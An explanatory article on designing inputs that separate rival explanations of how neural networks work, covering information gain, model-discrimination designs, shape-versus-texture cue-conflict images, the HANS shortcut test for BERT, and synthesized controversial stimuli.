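# Designing inputs that separate rival explanations of how a neural network works

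## Rival explanations, matching behaviour and informative inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training tunes the weights on examples until the network gives the desired outputs. The finished network may recognize handwritten digits, predict the next word of a sentence or complete a sum. Nobody writes down the internal procedure by which it turns an input into an output, so researchers have to work out this procedure, called the mechanism, after training. Their first evidence is often the network's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs.

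A network's behaviour can fit more than one explanation. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) gives the example of a network that sorts photographs into pets and wild animals. Owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so a network could score well by detecting traces of the camera and ignoring the animal. "It goes by the animal" and "it goes by the camera" are rival hypotheses because they cannot both be full accounts of the network. As long as every test photograph keeps the usual pairing of animal and camera, the network's answers fit both. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one hypothesis. A phone snapshot of a wolf would separate the two, because the animal hypothesis predicts "wild animal" and the camera hypothesis predicts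 "pet". An input on which rival hypotheses predict different outputs is called a discriminating input.

### What a match in behaviour establishes

Suppose three programs are written to take a whole number n and return the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. The first adds the numbers in turn. The second computes n(n + 1)/2. The third looks up the answer in a stored list for n up to 100 and returns 0 for anything larger.

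On a test set of numbers up to 100, all the programs give the same answers, so they are behaviourally equivalent on that set. The claim must name the set because the programs differ on the input 101, where the stored list returns 0 and the others return 5,151. The adding program and the formula agree on every whole number, so no input can separate them by output. They still follow different procedures, since the adding program needs more steps as n grows and the formula does not. This difference shows up in running times or in a record of the intermediate values.

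Cognitive scientists have names for the two stronger kinds of match. As Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, explain, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent when they compute the same input–output function. He called them strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and the functional architecture, in the account of LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures*, supplies the primitive operations from which algorithms are built up. The terms themselves are older than Pylyshyn's work of the 1980s: Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) already had "strong" and "weak" equivalence in a title. Richardson and colleagues match the distinction to the levels of analysis of the vision scientist David Marr, with weak equivalence as agreement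 about what a system computes and strong equivalence as agreement about how. (They go on to give "strong equivalence" a looser meaning of their own and rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard"; the older usage is the one kept below.)

A match on a test set is weaker than either, and it is all that an experiment on behaviour observes directly. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. This result fits both the explanation that Centaur follows the task as people do and the explanation that it exploits regularities in the choices. Richardson and colleagues report that Centaur often still fits people's choices when researchers delete the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use what the instructions mean.

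Some philosophers doubt that behaviour can ever settle which of several rival models is correct. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that no evidence available to cognitive scientists can bear on a choice among rival computational models unless the states in those models correlate with types of brain state, so research on mental procedures must be done alongside research on the brain. The argument has most force for models that are weakly equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. If two models differ on some input, the observed output for that input can still count against one of them, regardless of what is known about the brain.

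### Why accurate networks agree on ordinary inputs

Running two accurate models on a large test set turns up few inputs that separate them, partly because two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Two models with 99% accuracy therefore disagree on at most 2% of the test items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) make the same point about chance agreement in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two models with independent errors will both be right on 81% of the items if each is 90% accurate, but on only 25% if each is 50% accurate.

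The errors that remain also tend to coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate pairs had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and similar size. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of fifteen models, found that models failing a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models differed somewhat in which questions they missed.

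Models with quite different mechanisms could make the same mistakes because their training data is similar or because a wrong option happens to look attractive. Shared mistakes are therefore not enough to establish a shared mechanism, although Goel and colleagues cite an argument that they are a sign of one.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence of how a network works. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on data held out from training. The study found that such predictors behaved very differently in use, with examples from medical imaging, genomics, language processing and other fields. A larger sample of the same data may not help. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh,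 Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60,000 images of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink varied with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels in 26% of cases. Labels based purely on colour differ from the shape-based labels equally often.

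Khanzadeh and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error of a learner that sees only ordinary data. Suppose two candidate mechanisms fit everything that ordinary data can show, but differ on a fraction d of the possible edits. The learner cannot tell which mechanism is true, and whatever it concludes, it will be wrong on average about at least d/2 of the edits in one of the two cases. More ordinary data does not lower this bound. In-distribution inputs, those like the training data, keep the two cues together, so researchers have to separate them deliberately.

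### How much a test can tell

If each hypothesis gives only a probability for each answer, an input may separate the hypotheses sharply or hardly at all. Information theory provides a standard measure of how well an input separates them. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces the use of this measure in comparing experiments to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

The measure is based on entropy, which describes how uncertain one is. For hypotheses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) defines the expected information gain of a test as the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

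Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, about a network that answers "yes" or "no" are equally likely. On one input, both predict "yes" with probability 0.9. A and B remain equally likely whatever the network answers, so the test yields 0 bits of information. On another input, A predicts "yes" with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Before the test, the two answers are equally probable. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A rises to 0.9 after a "yes" and falls to 0.1 after a "no". Either way, the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The initial entropy was 1 bit, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

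| Probability of "yes" under A | Under B | Probability of A after "yes" | After "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

The calculation of how informative an input is does not use the correct answer. A very hard input is useless for choosing between two hypotheses if both predict that the network will fail on it, and an easy input may be enough to decide between them if their predictions differ.

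Evidence also accumulates across tests. *Knowing what to know* describes experiments on people in which researchers choose the most informative stimulus, observe the response, update the probabilities, and use them to choose the next stimulus. In the example, if "yes" has probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under its rival for each of two different inputs, two "yes" answers would put the odds at 81 to 1 in favour of A, provided that the answers are independent under each hypothesis. The second test needs a new input if the network always gives the same output for the same input, because repeating the first would add no evidence.

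The main weakness of the measure is that it takes the list of hypotheses, and the probabilities each assigns, as given. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that its effectiveness depends on how well the assumed model matches the process that produces the data. If the true explanation is an unlisted hypothesis C, and C agrees with A on every input chosen to separate A from B, the experimenter will end up confident in A.

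### Statistical designs for choosing between models

Statisticians studied this problem long before it became pressing for neural networks, mostly for chemical and physical processes. *Robust discrimination designs* (Wiens, 2009) summarizes the early rules, including one that Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965 for two rival formulas. The experimenter fits both formulas to the observations so far, then takes the next observation at the point x where the squared difference between their predictions, {η₁(x) − η₀(x)}², is largest.

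Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, distinguished research that aims to discover a mechanism from research that only estimates an output, and extended the sequential approach to several candidate models. Their criterion was the expected fall in entropy, but this involved an integral that was hard to compute, so they maximized an upper bound on it. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, thought it odd to maximize an upper bound rather than a lower one, and warned that the rule could favour experiments that reveal a lot about hypotheses the data had already nearly ruled out. But their simulations also showed the benefit of choosing experiments by an information rule, which in this case coincided with Box and Hill's. Finding the one coin among twelve with a slightly different chance of heads took about 6,060 tosses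 on average with the rule, compared with about 24,200 when coins were chosen at random.

A rival model usually has parameters that can be adjusted to fit the data, which is also a problem when testing explanations of neural networks. In 1975, Atkinson and Fedorov assumed that one model was true, with known parameters, and looked for the set of inputs that maximised the squared gap between the two models after refitting the rival to make that gap as small as possible. Without the refitting, a gap might only show that the rival's parameters were badly chosen. Statisticians call such a design T-optimal.

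Wiens compares two formulas that give similar curves, the Michaelis–Menten formula from enzyme chemistry, 1.22x/(0.91 + x), and the exponential formula 1 − e⁻ˣ. Between x = 0.1 and x = 5 they never differ by more than about 0.045, and the gap is widest at x = 0.3. With all twenty observations at that point, a test with a 10% false-alarm rate detects the difference 73% of the time when the noise variance is 0.01. When the variance is 1, it detects the difference only 14% of the time, even though this is the best input. Wiens also objects that all the early methods assume one of the candidates is exactly right. When he allows both formulas to be slightly wrong, his design spreads the observations over ten points, and the detection rate in the low-noise case falls from 73% to 54%.

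Neuroscientists have applied the same ideas. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, simulated a neuron that added the contributions of two subunits and tested whether an experimenter could distinguish it from one that multiplied them. After a first round of stimuli, a standard statistical score picked the right model about half the time, no better than guessing. After a further 500 stimuli chosen to separate the two models, it picked the right one in 24 of 25 runs. Extra random stimuli did not improve its accuracy. With two models and Gaussian noise, their best stimulus maximizes the squared difference between the models' predictions, which is Hunter and Reiner's rule.

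Finding good inputs sometimes requires a computer. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a 2018 study in which experts in economics and behavioural science designed a game to separate rival models, but their design cost more and revealed less than a computed one. The paper also notes that when there are few models and little noise, a design made by hand may separate the models almost perfectly.

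### What a sound test needs

A large, repeatable effect can still be useless for choosing between explanations. Language models often answer better when they write out intermediate steps. The content of the steps may cause the improvement, or the extra text may simply give the network more rounds of computation, regardless of content. Both accounts predict the improvement, so observing it again favours neither. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) adds a third account, based on the network's internal states, and sets three conditions for an experiment that could decide between them. The experiment must vary one candidate cause at a time. Each manipulation needs a matched control, in this case a text that requires as much computation but lacks the relevant content. The researcher must also fix in advance which result would support which hypothesis. Wang cites earlier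 work in which meaningless filler text kept much of the gain on some tasks, as the computation account predicts.

The phone snapshot of a wolf fails the second condition because it differs from a professional's photograph in more than the camera. The distance and framing probably differ too, and there may be a zoo fence behind the animal. If the network answers "pet", any of these differences might be responsible. A better test would photograph the same wolf from the same spot with both cameras. Researchers would decide beforehand that an answer that changes with the camera supports the camera hypothesis, and that an answer of "wild animal" for both photographs counts against it.

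Even then, the hypothesis yields a prediction only with auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the second camera leaves the traces the network is supposed to detect. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after Pierre Duhem. Golan and colleagues faced a version of it when they compared digit-recognizing networks with people. Such networks usually end in a stage that makes the probabilities of the ten digits sum to one, as if every image contained exactly one digit. But a person may see no digit in an image, or two. If a network assigns a high probability to 7 where people see nothing, the cause may be the features it has learned or only that last stage. The researchers therefore gave each digit its own yes-or-no output and rescaled the networks' confidence. Neither change alters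 which digit a network ranks first, so any mismatch in the ranking had to come from elsewhere.

### Two ways to use the method

Neuroscientists and psychologists use neural networks as hypotheses about how a brain or a person works. A network that classifies images serves as a precise theory of human vision because it gives a prediction for any image. Golan and colleagues searched for images on which such networks make contradictory predictions, so that people's responses must count against at least one of them. However, responses vary, and every trial takes a subject's time. The network that best matches the responses may also be a poor theory that was compared only with worse ones, and no network in their study fully explained what people saw.

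In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside artificial networks, the network is the unknown and the hypotheses are algorithms it might be running. Trials are easy to run, the network often gives the same answer each time it receives the same input, and a researcher who runs out of useful inputs can look at the internal activity or change it. Forming hypotheses is harder, because someone has to think of an algorithm and state it precisely enough to predict outputs.

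Khanzadeh and colleagues turned this second use into an explicit procedure. They start with a set of candidate mechanisms for an image-reading network, find an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, run it, and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result. They repeat this until no intervention below a chosen cost separates the remaining candidates. If the true mechanism was in the starting set, every remaining candidate then correctly predicts the network's behaviour under all interventions below that cost, including untested ones. On the coloured digits, the procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

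The guarantee holds only if the set of candidates includes the true explanation. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, so the set did not contain the true explanation, yet the procedure could still finish and issue its guarantee with no sign of a problem. Twenty more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

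## Images and sentences built by hand to set two cues against each other

The phone snapshot of a wolf sets two cues, the animal and the camera, against each other. Two widely used tests of neural networks do the same. One, from 2018, uses images in which shape conflicts with texture, and the other, from 2019, uses sentences in which word overlap conflicts with grammar. Researchers still dispute what the image results mean, and the sentence results depend heavily on the training run.

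### A cat's outline with an elephant's skin

In the 2010s the standard networks for recognizing objects were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small filters across an image and combine the results over increasingly large regions. Researchers usually trained them on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes two rival hypotheses about how these networks recognize objects. The shape hypothesis is that a CNN assembles edges into parts and parts into whole objects. The texture hypothesis is that local surface patterns, such as fur, matter more than overall shape. Visualizations of the later layers often highlighted object parts, which supported the shape hypothesis. But networks that could use only small patches of an image, without relating distant patches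 to each other, also reached high accuracy on ImageNet, which supported the texture hypothesis.

Geirhos and colleagues first tested people and networks on black silhouettes and edge drawings, which have no texture. The networks did much worse. This fits the texture hypothesis, but CNNs might also do badly on any image that looks unlike a photograph. The researchers therefore wanted images that kept the statistics of natural photographs and still set shape against texture.

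The researchers made the images with style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. All four networks in the study classified every one of these pictures correctly, so they could recognize each cue, at least before the mixing. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. One, for example, has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin texture. They excluded 80 images from the analysis because their shape and texture came from the same category and so didn't conflict.

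Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The shares below include only answers that matched one of the two cues.

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

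Another group of people still gave many shape answers when the researchers asked them to ignore the shape and name the texture. The networks' preference was less stable, and it weakened when the researchers cut a piece of texture to the outline of an object instead of using style transfer.

The preference for texture also changed with training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave 81% shape answers, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. The architecture alone therefore does not determine the preference for texture.

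### Preference and reliance

The shape share is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same share as one that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. The share can also rise only because a network has become worse at recognizing textures.

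Many answers name neither cue and are ignored. When Kim and colleagues let a range of CNNs choose among all the ImageNet classes, the networks named the shape on an average of 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%. People also had trouble naming the texture. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape.

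Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to forcing a network to choose between shape and texture. They argue that a network might follow texture when the two conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, yet still depend on shape when it classifies ordinary photographs. They also found faults in the images. The texture pictures also contain colour and pieces of contour. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole image receives more evidence for the texture. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

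They instead weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy falls. They took 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, and altered each in four ways. Cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the global shape, and using a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter that mostly spares edges reduces texture, and converting the image to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people classified the photographs by choosing from written category names, and each person saw only one version of any photograph. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

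| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, and that better training substantially reduces this reliance.

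The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that a ResNet-50 with basic training can recognize objects without much of their global shape. They disagree about what it uses instead, and the cue-conflict images could not settle that. For many man-made objects, the "texture" was a picture of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles, and each copy has a local shape. A network that detects local shapes would therefore tend to give the texture answer. The images separate global shape from local cues but not local shape from texture, because local shape was not one of the two hypotheses under test.

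The results for people are good evidence that preferring a cue is different from relying on it. People chose the shape almost every time the cues conflicted, yet they lost very little accuracy when the 3-by-3 shuffle broke up the global shape.

The suppression results also have a weakness, because the treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Some of the gap between 79.5 and 27.6 may reflect the stronger treatment. Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. As a control, the researchers drew those edges over unshuffled photographs. The edges alone lowered the basic ResNet-50's score a lot, but shuffling lowered it more. With a 4-by-4 grid, the network scored 81% with the edges alone and 55% with real shuffling. With an 8-by-8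 grid, the figures were 54% and 7%.

Kim and colleagues built a third set of stimuli, each showing a shape or a texture with as little of the other as possible. The texture preference of a ResNet-50 was 0.49 on these, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But they measured shape on ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as clocks, and texture on ten different categories, such as strawberries. This is a reasonable test of whether a network can use each cue alone, but weaker evidence about which cue it would rely on if both were present.

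### A reply using squares and circles

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, defends the texture hypothesis and attributes much of the disagreement to the stimuli. Kayyam argues that the original images put texture in the background and that the suppressed images still contain some of the cue they are meant to lack. Kayyam instead trained networks on a much smaller task, in which they learned to distinguish squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots. The training set had 5,000 images, each 28 pixels wide, and either cue alone was enough to solve the task. Kayyam then tested the networks on images with the fillings swapped, with texture alone, and with shape alone.

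The networks followed texture when the cues conflicted and were more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone, so the two kinds of test agreed. Kayyam explains the earlier clash by saying that a network can be sensitive to shape even if shape doesn't determine its answer when the cues conflict. An abstract of the same work, *Position*, adds that most evidence for shape bias reflects reliance on local fragments. *Position* therefore interprets the loss from shuffling as a failure to recognize shape, whereas Burgert and colleagues interpret it as reliance on shape. The dispute is partly about whether a fragment of contour counts as shape.

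Kayyam also argues that texture bias comes from the architecture of CNNs, which favours local patterns, and that more data will not remove it. The experiment gives this only limited support, because texture alone also beat shape alone in a fully connected network, which has no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. Stripes and dots may be easier to learn than outlines at this size. Training on the repainted ImageNet also shifted a CNN's preference a long way with no change in architecture. Kayyam replies that such training changes behaviour and leaves the mechanism intact, but none of these tests measured the network's internals.

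Testing whether a network uses global shape requires images that hold the local pieces fixed. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses images in which the same pieces form different objects depending on their arrangement. Across 86 networks, neither ImageNet accuracy nor the usual shape-versus-texture score fully explained how well a network handled these images, so a single scale from texture to shape leaves out at least this ability.

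### Word overlap against grammar

The language test uses natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, that is, whether the second must be true if the first is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A network could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Swapping "judge" and "actor" in the first sentence separates these explanations, because the words still overlap but the first sentence no longer entails the second.

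In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three such shortcuts. Each one after the first is a special case of the one above it in the table.

| Shortcut | Second sentence treated as entailed if | Example where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all its words occur in the first | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor |
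| Subsequence | it is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
| Constituent | it is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

Networks trained on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, could be expected to learn these shortcuts. Among the training pairs with complete word overlap, 2,158 support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. More than half of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence only, so a network could handle them by learning a separate rule about "not".

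HANS contains 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates, and the shortcuts give the right answer on half of them. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that a network could not reject a sentence merely because it was absurd, as "The book read the student" would be. They also used only verbs that had appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar grammar alone would not explain a failure.

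Four networks trained on MNLI, including BERT, a language model that had first learned from a large body of general text, were nearly perfect on the pairs where the shortcuts work. On the others they mostly scored below 10%. A network that found the sentences confusing and guessed would score about 50%, whereas one that followed a shortcut would score 0%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that exchange subject and object, but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with "The actor saw the doctor", so the plain overlap rule does not describe its behavior exactly.

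People can usually judge these sentences correctly. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy. The average for 95 online workers was 76%, and they did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed from the first. The networks' errors, by contrast, were almost all in one direction.

HANS, however, uses only pairs with complete word overlap, so it never compares high overlap with low. A network that answered "entailment" to any short, simple sentence would get the same scores as one that relied on overlap. This is a real possibility, since *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that ordinary trained models answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS. McCoy and colleagues cite a test that helps to address this problem, in which Naik and others added "and true is true" to the second sentence of MNLI pairs. The addition reduces the overlap without changing the correct answer, and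 this test also found evidence for the overlap shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues think that BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed for HANS, but failed because training on MNLI did little to make it use that information for inference. In other tests, the same version of BERT had done well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, the networks generally did very well on HANS. Some of the improvement came from learning the templates. After training without one type of passive sentence, BERT scored 0% on that type, perhaps because it had learned that passives never lead to an entailment.

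HANS was written for earlier networks, but *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) uses 3,000 pairs per shortcut from it to test large language models. Researchers have also developed counterfactual tasks for these models by changing one rule of a familiar task.

### A hundred networks from one recipe

The first HANS study tested one trained copy of BERT. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. All 100 started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same MNLI data, differing only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small final stage that outputs the label.

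On ordinary MNLI pairs, the accuracy of the 100 networks ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two networks gave the same label on 93.1% of the pairs on average. They were also fairly consistent on most of HANS, but they differed greatly on the pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer.

| Pairs | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Overlap misleading, all types | 5% | 28% | 55% |
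| – subject and object exchanged | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A statement such as "BERT trained on MNLI uses word overlap" is therefore much truer of some of these networks than others. A researcher who trained one copy could have reported complete failure on exchanged subjects and objects, or success on two thirds of them. Every run failed almost completely on the passives, so a conclusion about the whole training recipe is safer there. The best networks do not fit the grammar hypothesis well either, since the highest overall score on the misleading pairs was 55% and a network that reliably applied the rules of grammar would score close to 100%.

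The training recipe is thus underspecified, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that small accidents determine which of many equally good sets of weights a run reaches. Their test did not examine the weights themselves. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and others did, and found that sorting the 100 networks by their scores on the overlap pairs gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by region of weight space. Two networks are in the same region if one can move between their weights without passing through much worse ones. The differences on HANS thus correspond to differences in the weights that accuracy on MNLI did not reveal.

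The variation persists in newer work. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of how to find and remove shortcuts in text classifiers, ordinary BERT networks average 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the misleading overlap pairs, with a spread of 9.8 points. Training against the shortcuts it finds raises the average on those pairs to 54.3%, but also widens the spread to 18.9 points.

### From the winning cue to the mechanism

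A conflict test with well-made inputs shows which cue wins at the strengths the designer chose, but several mechanisms can produce the same winner. Suppose a network measures the evidence for texture and for shape on a scale from 0 to 1. It might use only texture, use shape only when it detects no texture, or weigh both, with texture counting three times as much. All three rules choose texture when the cues conflict and both have strength 1.

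| Rule | Both at full strength | Shape alone | Texture 0.2, shape 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture only | texture | guesses | texture |
| Texture first, then shape | texture | shape | texture |
| Weighted sum, 3 to 1 | texture | shape | shape |

In the last column, the weighted sum gives texture 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and shape 1, so the answer is shape. Removing texture separates the first rule from the other two, and varying the strength of the conflict separates those two from each other. Further inputs, designed by hand or found by computer search, can therefore still rule out explanations. But none of the columns would show how the network measures texture.

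A network may still represent a cue that doesn't determine its answer. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work that found shape information in the deeper layers of CNNs, even though the networks did not consistently use it to classify.

Evidence from sentences suggests that the shortcut and its rival share parts. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) looked for subnetworks within BERT that could do the MNLI task on their own. Nine attention heads, the components that move information between words, appeared in every such subnetwork, including those that did not generalize at all. Most of the nine followed simple patterns, consistent with computing shallow features of the text. Removing some of them from the full network made it worse at the sentence pairs that contradict the shortcut, which should not have happened if BERT kept the shortcut and a grammatical procedure in separate places.

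## Synthesized images on which vision models disagree

The cue-conflict images set two cues against each other, so they could test only cues that someone had already named. If the rival hypotheses are working computer models, a program can instead search for images that discriminate between them. The program needs only the models' outputs, so the researcher doesn't have to know which features the models use. Golan and colleagues searched for such images to compare neural networks as theories of human vision.

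### An earlier method for image quality

The approach grew out of research on perceived quantities such as contrast and image quality, where a model gives each image a single number. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) proposed having a computer synthesize the images on which two such models differ most.

Wang and Simoncelli demonstrated the method on two measures of how badly a photograph has been damaged. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between the pixels of the damaged photograph and the original. The structural similarity index compares local patterns in the two. The program changes a damaged photograph without changing its mean squared error, and looks for the versions with the highest and lowest structural similarity. If people easily see a difference between these two versions, mean squared error has missed something that matters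 to human vision. The program then swaps the roles of the two measures. Wang and Simoncelli judge the better measure to be the one whose highest- and lowest-scoring versions people can tell apart more easily.

*I Am Going MAD* (2020) applied the idea to image classifiers without synthesizing any images. Its method searches a large unlabelled collection for the images on which classifiers disagree most strongly, and ranks a classifier higher if it is harder to refute. Golan and colleagues accept that such natural disagreements are useful, but they don't consider them a severe test, because the photographs still resemble the training data.

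Their own method compares categories, such as "3" and "7", rather than single numbers as the older maximum differentiation method does. Also unlike maximum differentiation, it uses one image to push both models in opposite directions. This can be any possible image, including one that doesn't resemble a photograph.

### The controversiality score

An image selected or synthesized so that models respond to it differently is a controversial stimulus. To search for one, the program needs a number that is high when two models disagree confidently. Suppose the aim is an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3. If each model's probabilities for the ten digits sum to one, the smaller of two numbers is enough, namely A's probability for 7 and B's probability for 3. But with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, a model could report a 3 and a 7 in the same image. Golan and colleagues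 therefore took the minimum of four numbers:

c(x) = min { p_A(7 | x), 1 − p_A(3 | x), p_B(3 | x), 1 − p_B(7 | x) }

Here p_A(7 | x) is the probability A assigns to image x containing a 7. The invented values below show how the score behaves.

| Image | A: 7 | A: 3 | B: 7 | B: 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary 7 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B reports both digits | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
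| Controversial image | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The two-number version would have given the middle image 0.80, although both models detect a 7 in it. Averaging the four numbers instead of taking their minimum would give the ordinary 7 about 0.5, because it fully meets A's half of the requirement.

The search started from random noise. The program worked out whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the score, adjusted all the pixels accordingly, and repeated this until the score stopped rising. This method, called gradient ascent, took 373 steps in one published example. The program maximized a smoothed version of the minimum, computed from the logits, which are a network's raw outputs before they are converted to probabilities. If an image scored below 0.85, the program started again from new noise, up to five times, and the researchers accepted only images that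 scored at least 0.75.

The search started from noise so that anything recognizable in the result would come from the models. If it had started from a handwritten 3, people might have recognized the remains of that 3, and their answers would have provided little evidence about either model.

Ideally, Golan and colleagues would have chosen images by expected information gain, but this is hard to calculate for large vision networks without strong assumptions. They used a simpler score that compares two models at a time and ignores how much people's answers will vary, so people may disagree with one another about a high-scoring image.

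### Why the search needs no correct label

An adversarial example is an input built to make a model answer wrongly, so its designer needs some way to decide which answer is correct. Designers usually start from a labelled photograph, change it only slightly, and assume that the label still holds. This assumption is safe for changes too small to see. Larger changes might make a picture of a cat look like a dog to people as well, and then a model that answers "dog" would be correct.

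A controversial stimulus avoids the problem because the two models give it incompatible labels, so it must be an adversarial example for at least one of them, whatever the correct label is. An adversarial example does not always separate the two models, since it can fool both in the same way. Golan and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a special case of controversial stimuli in which one of the two "models" is the ground truth.

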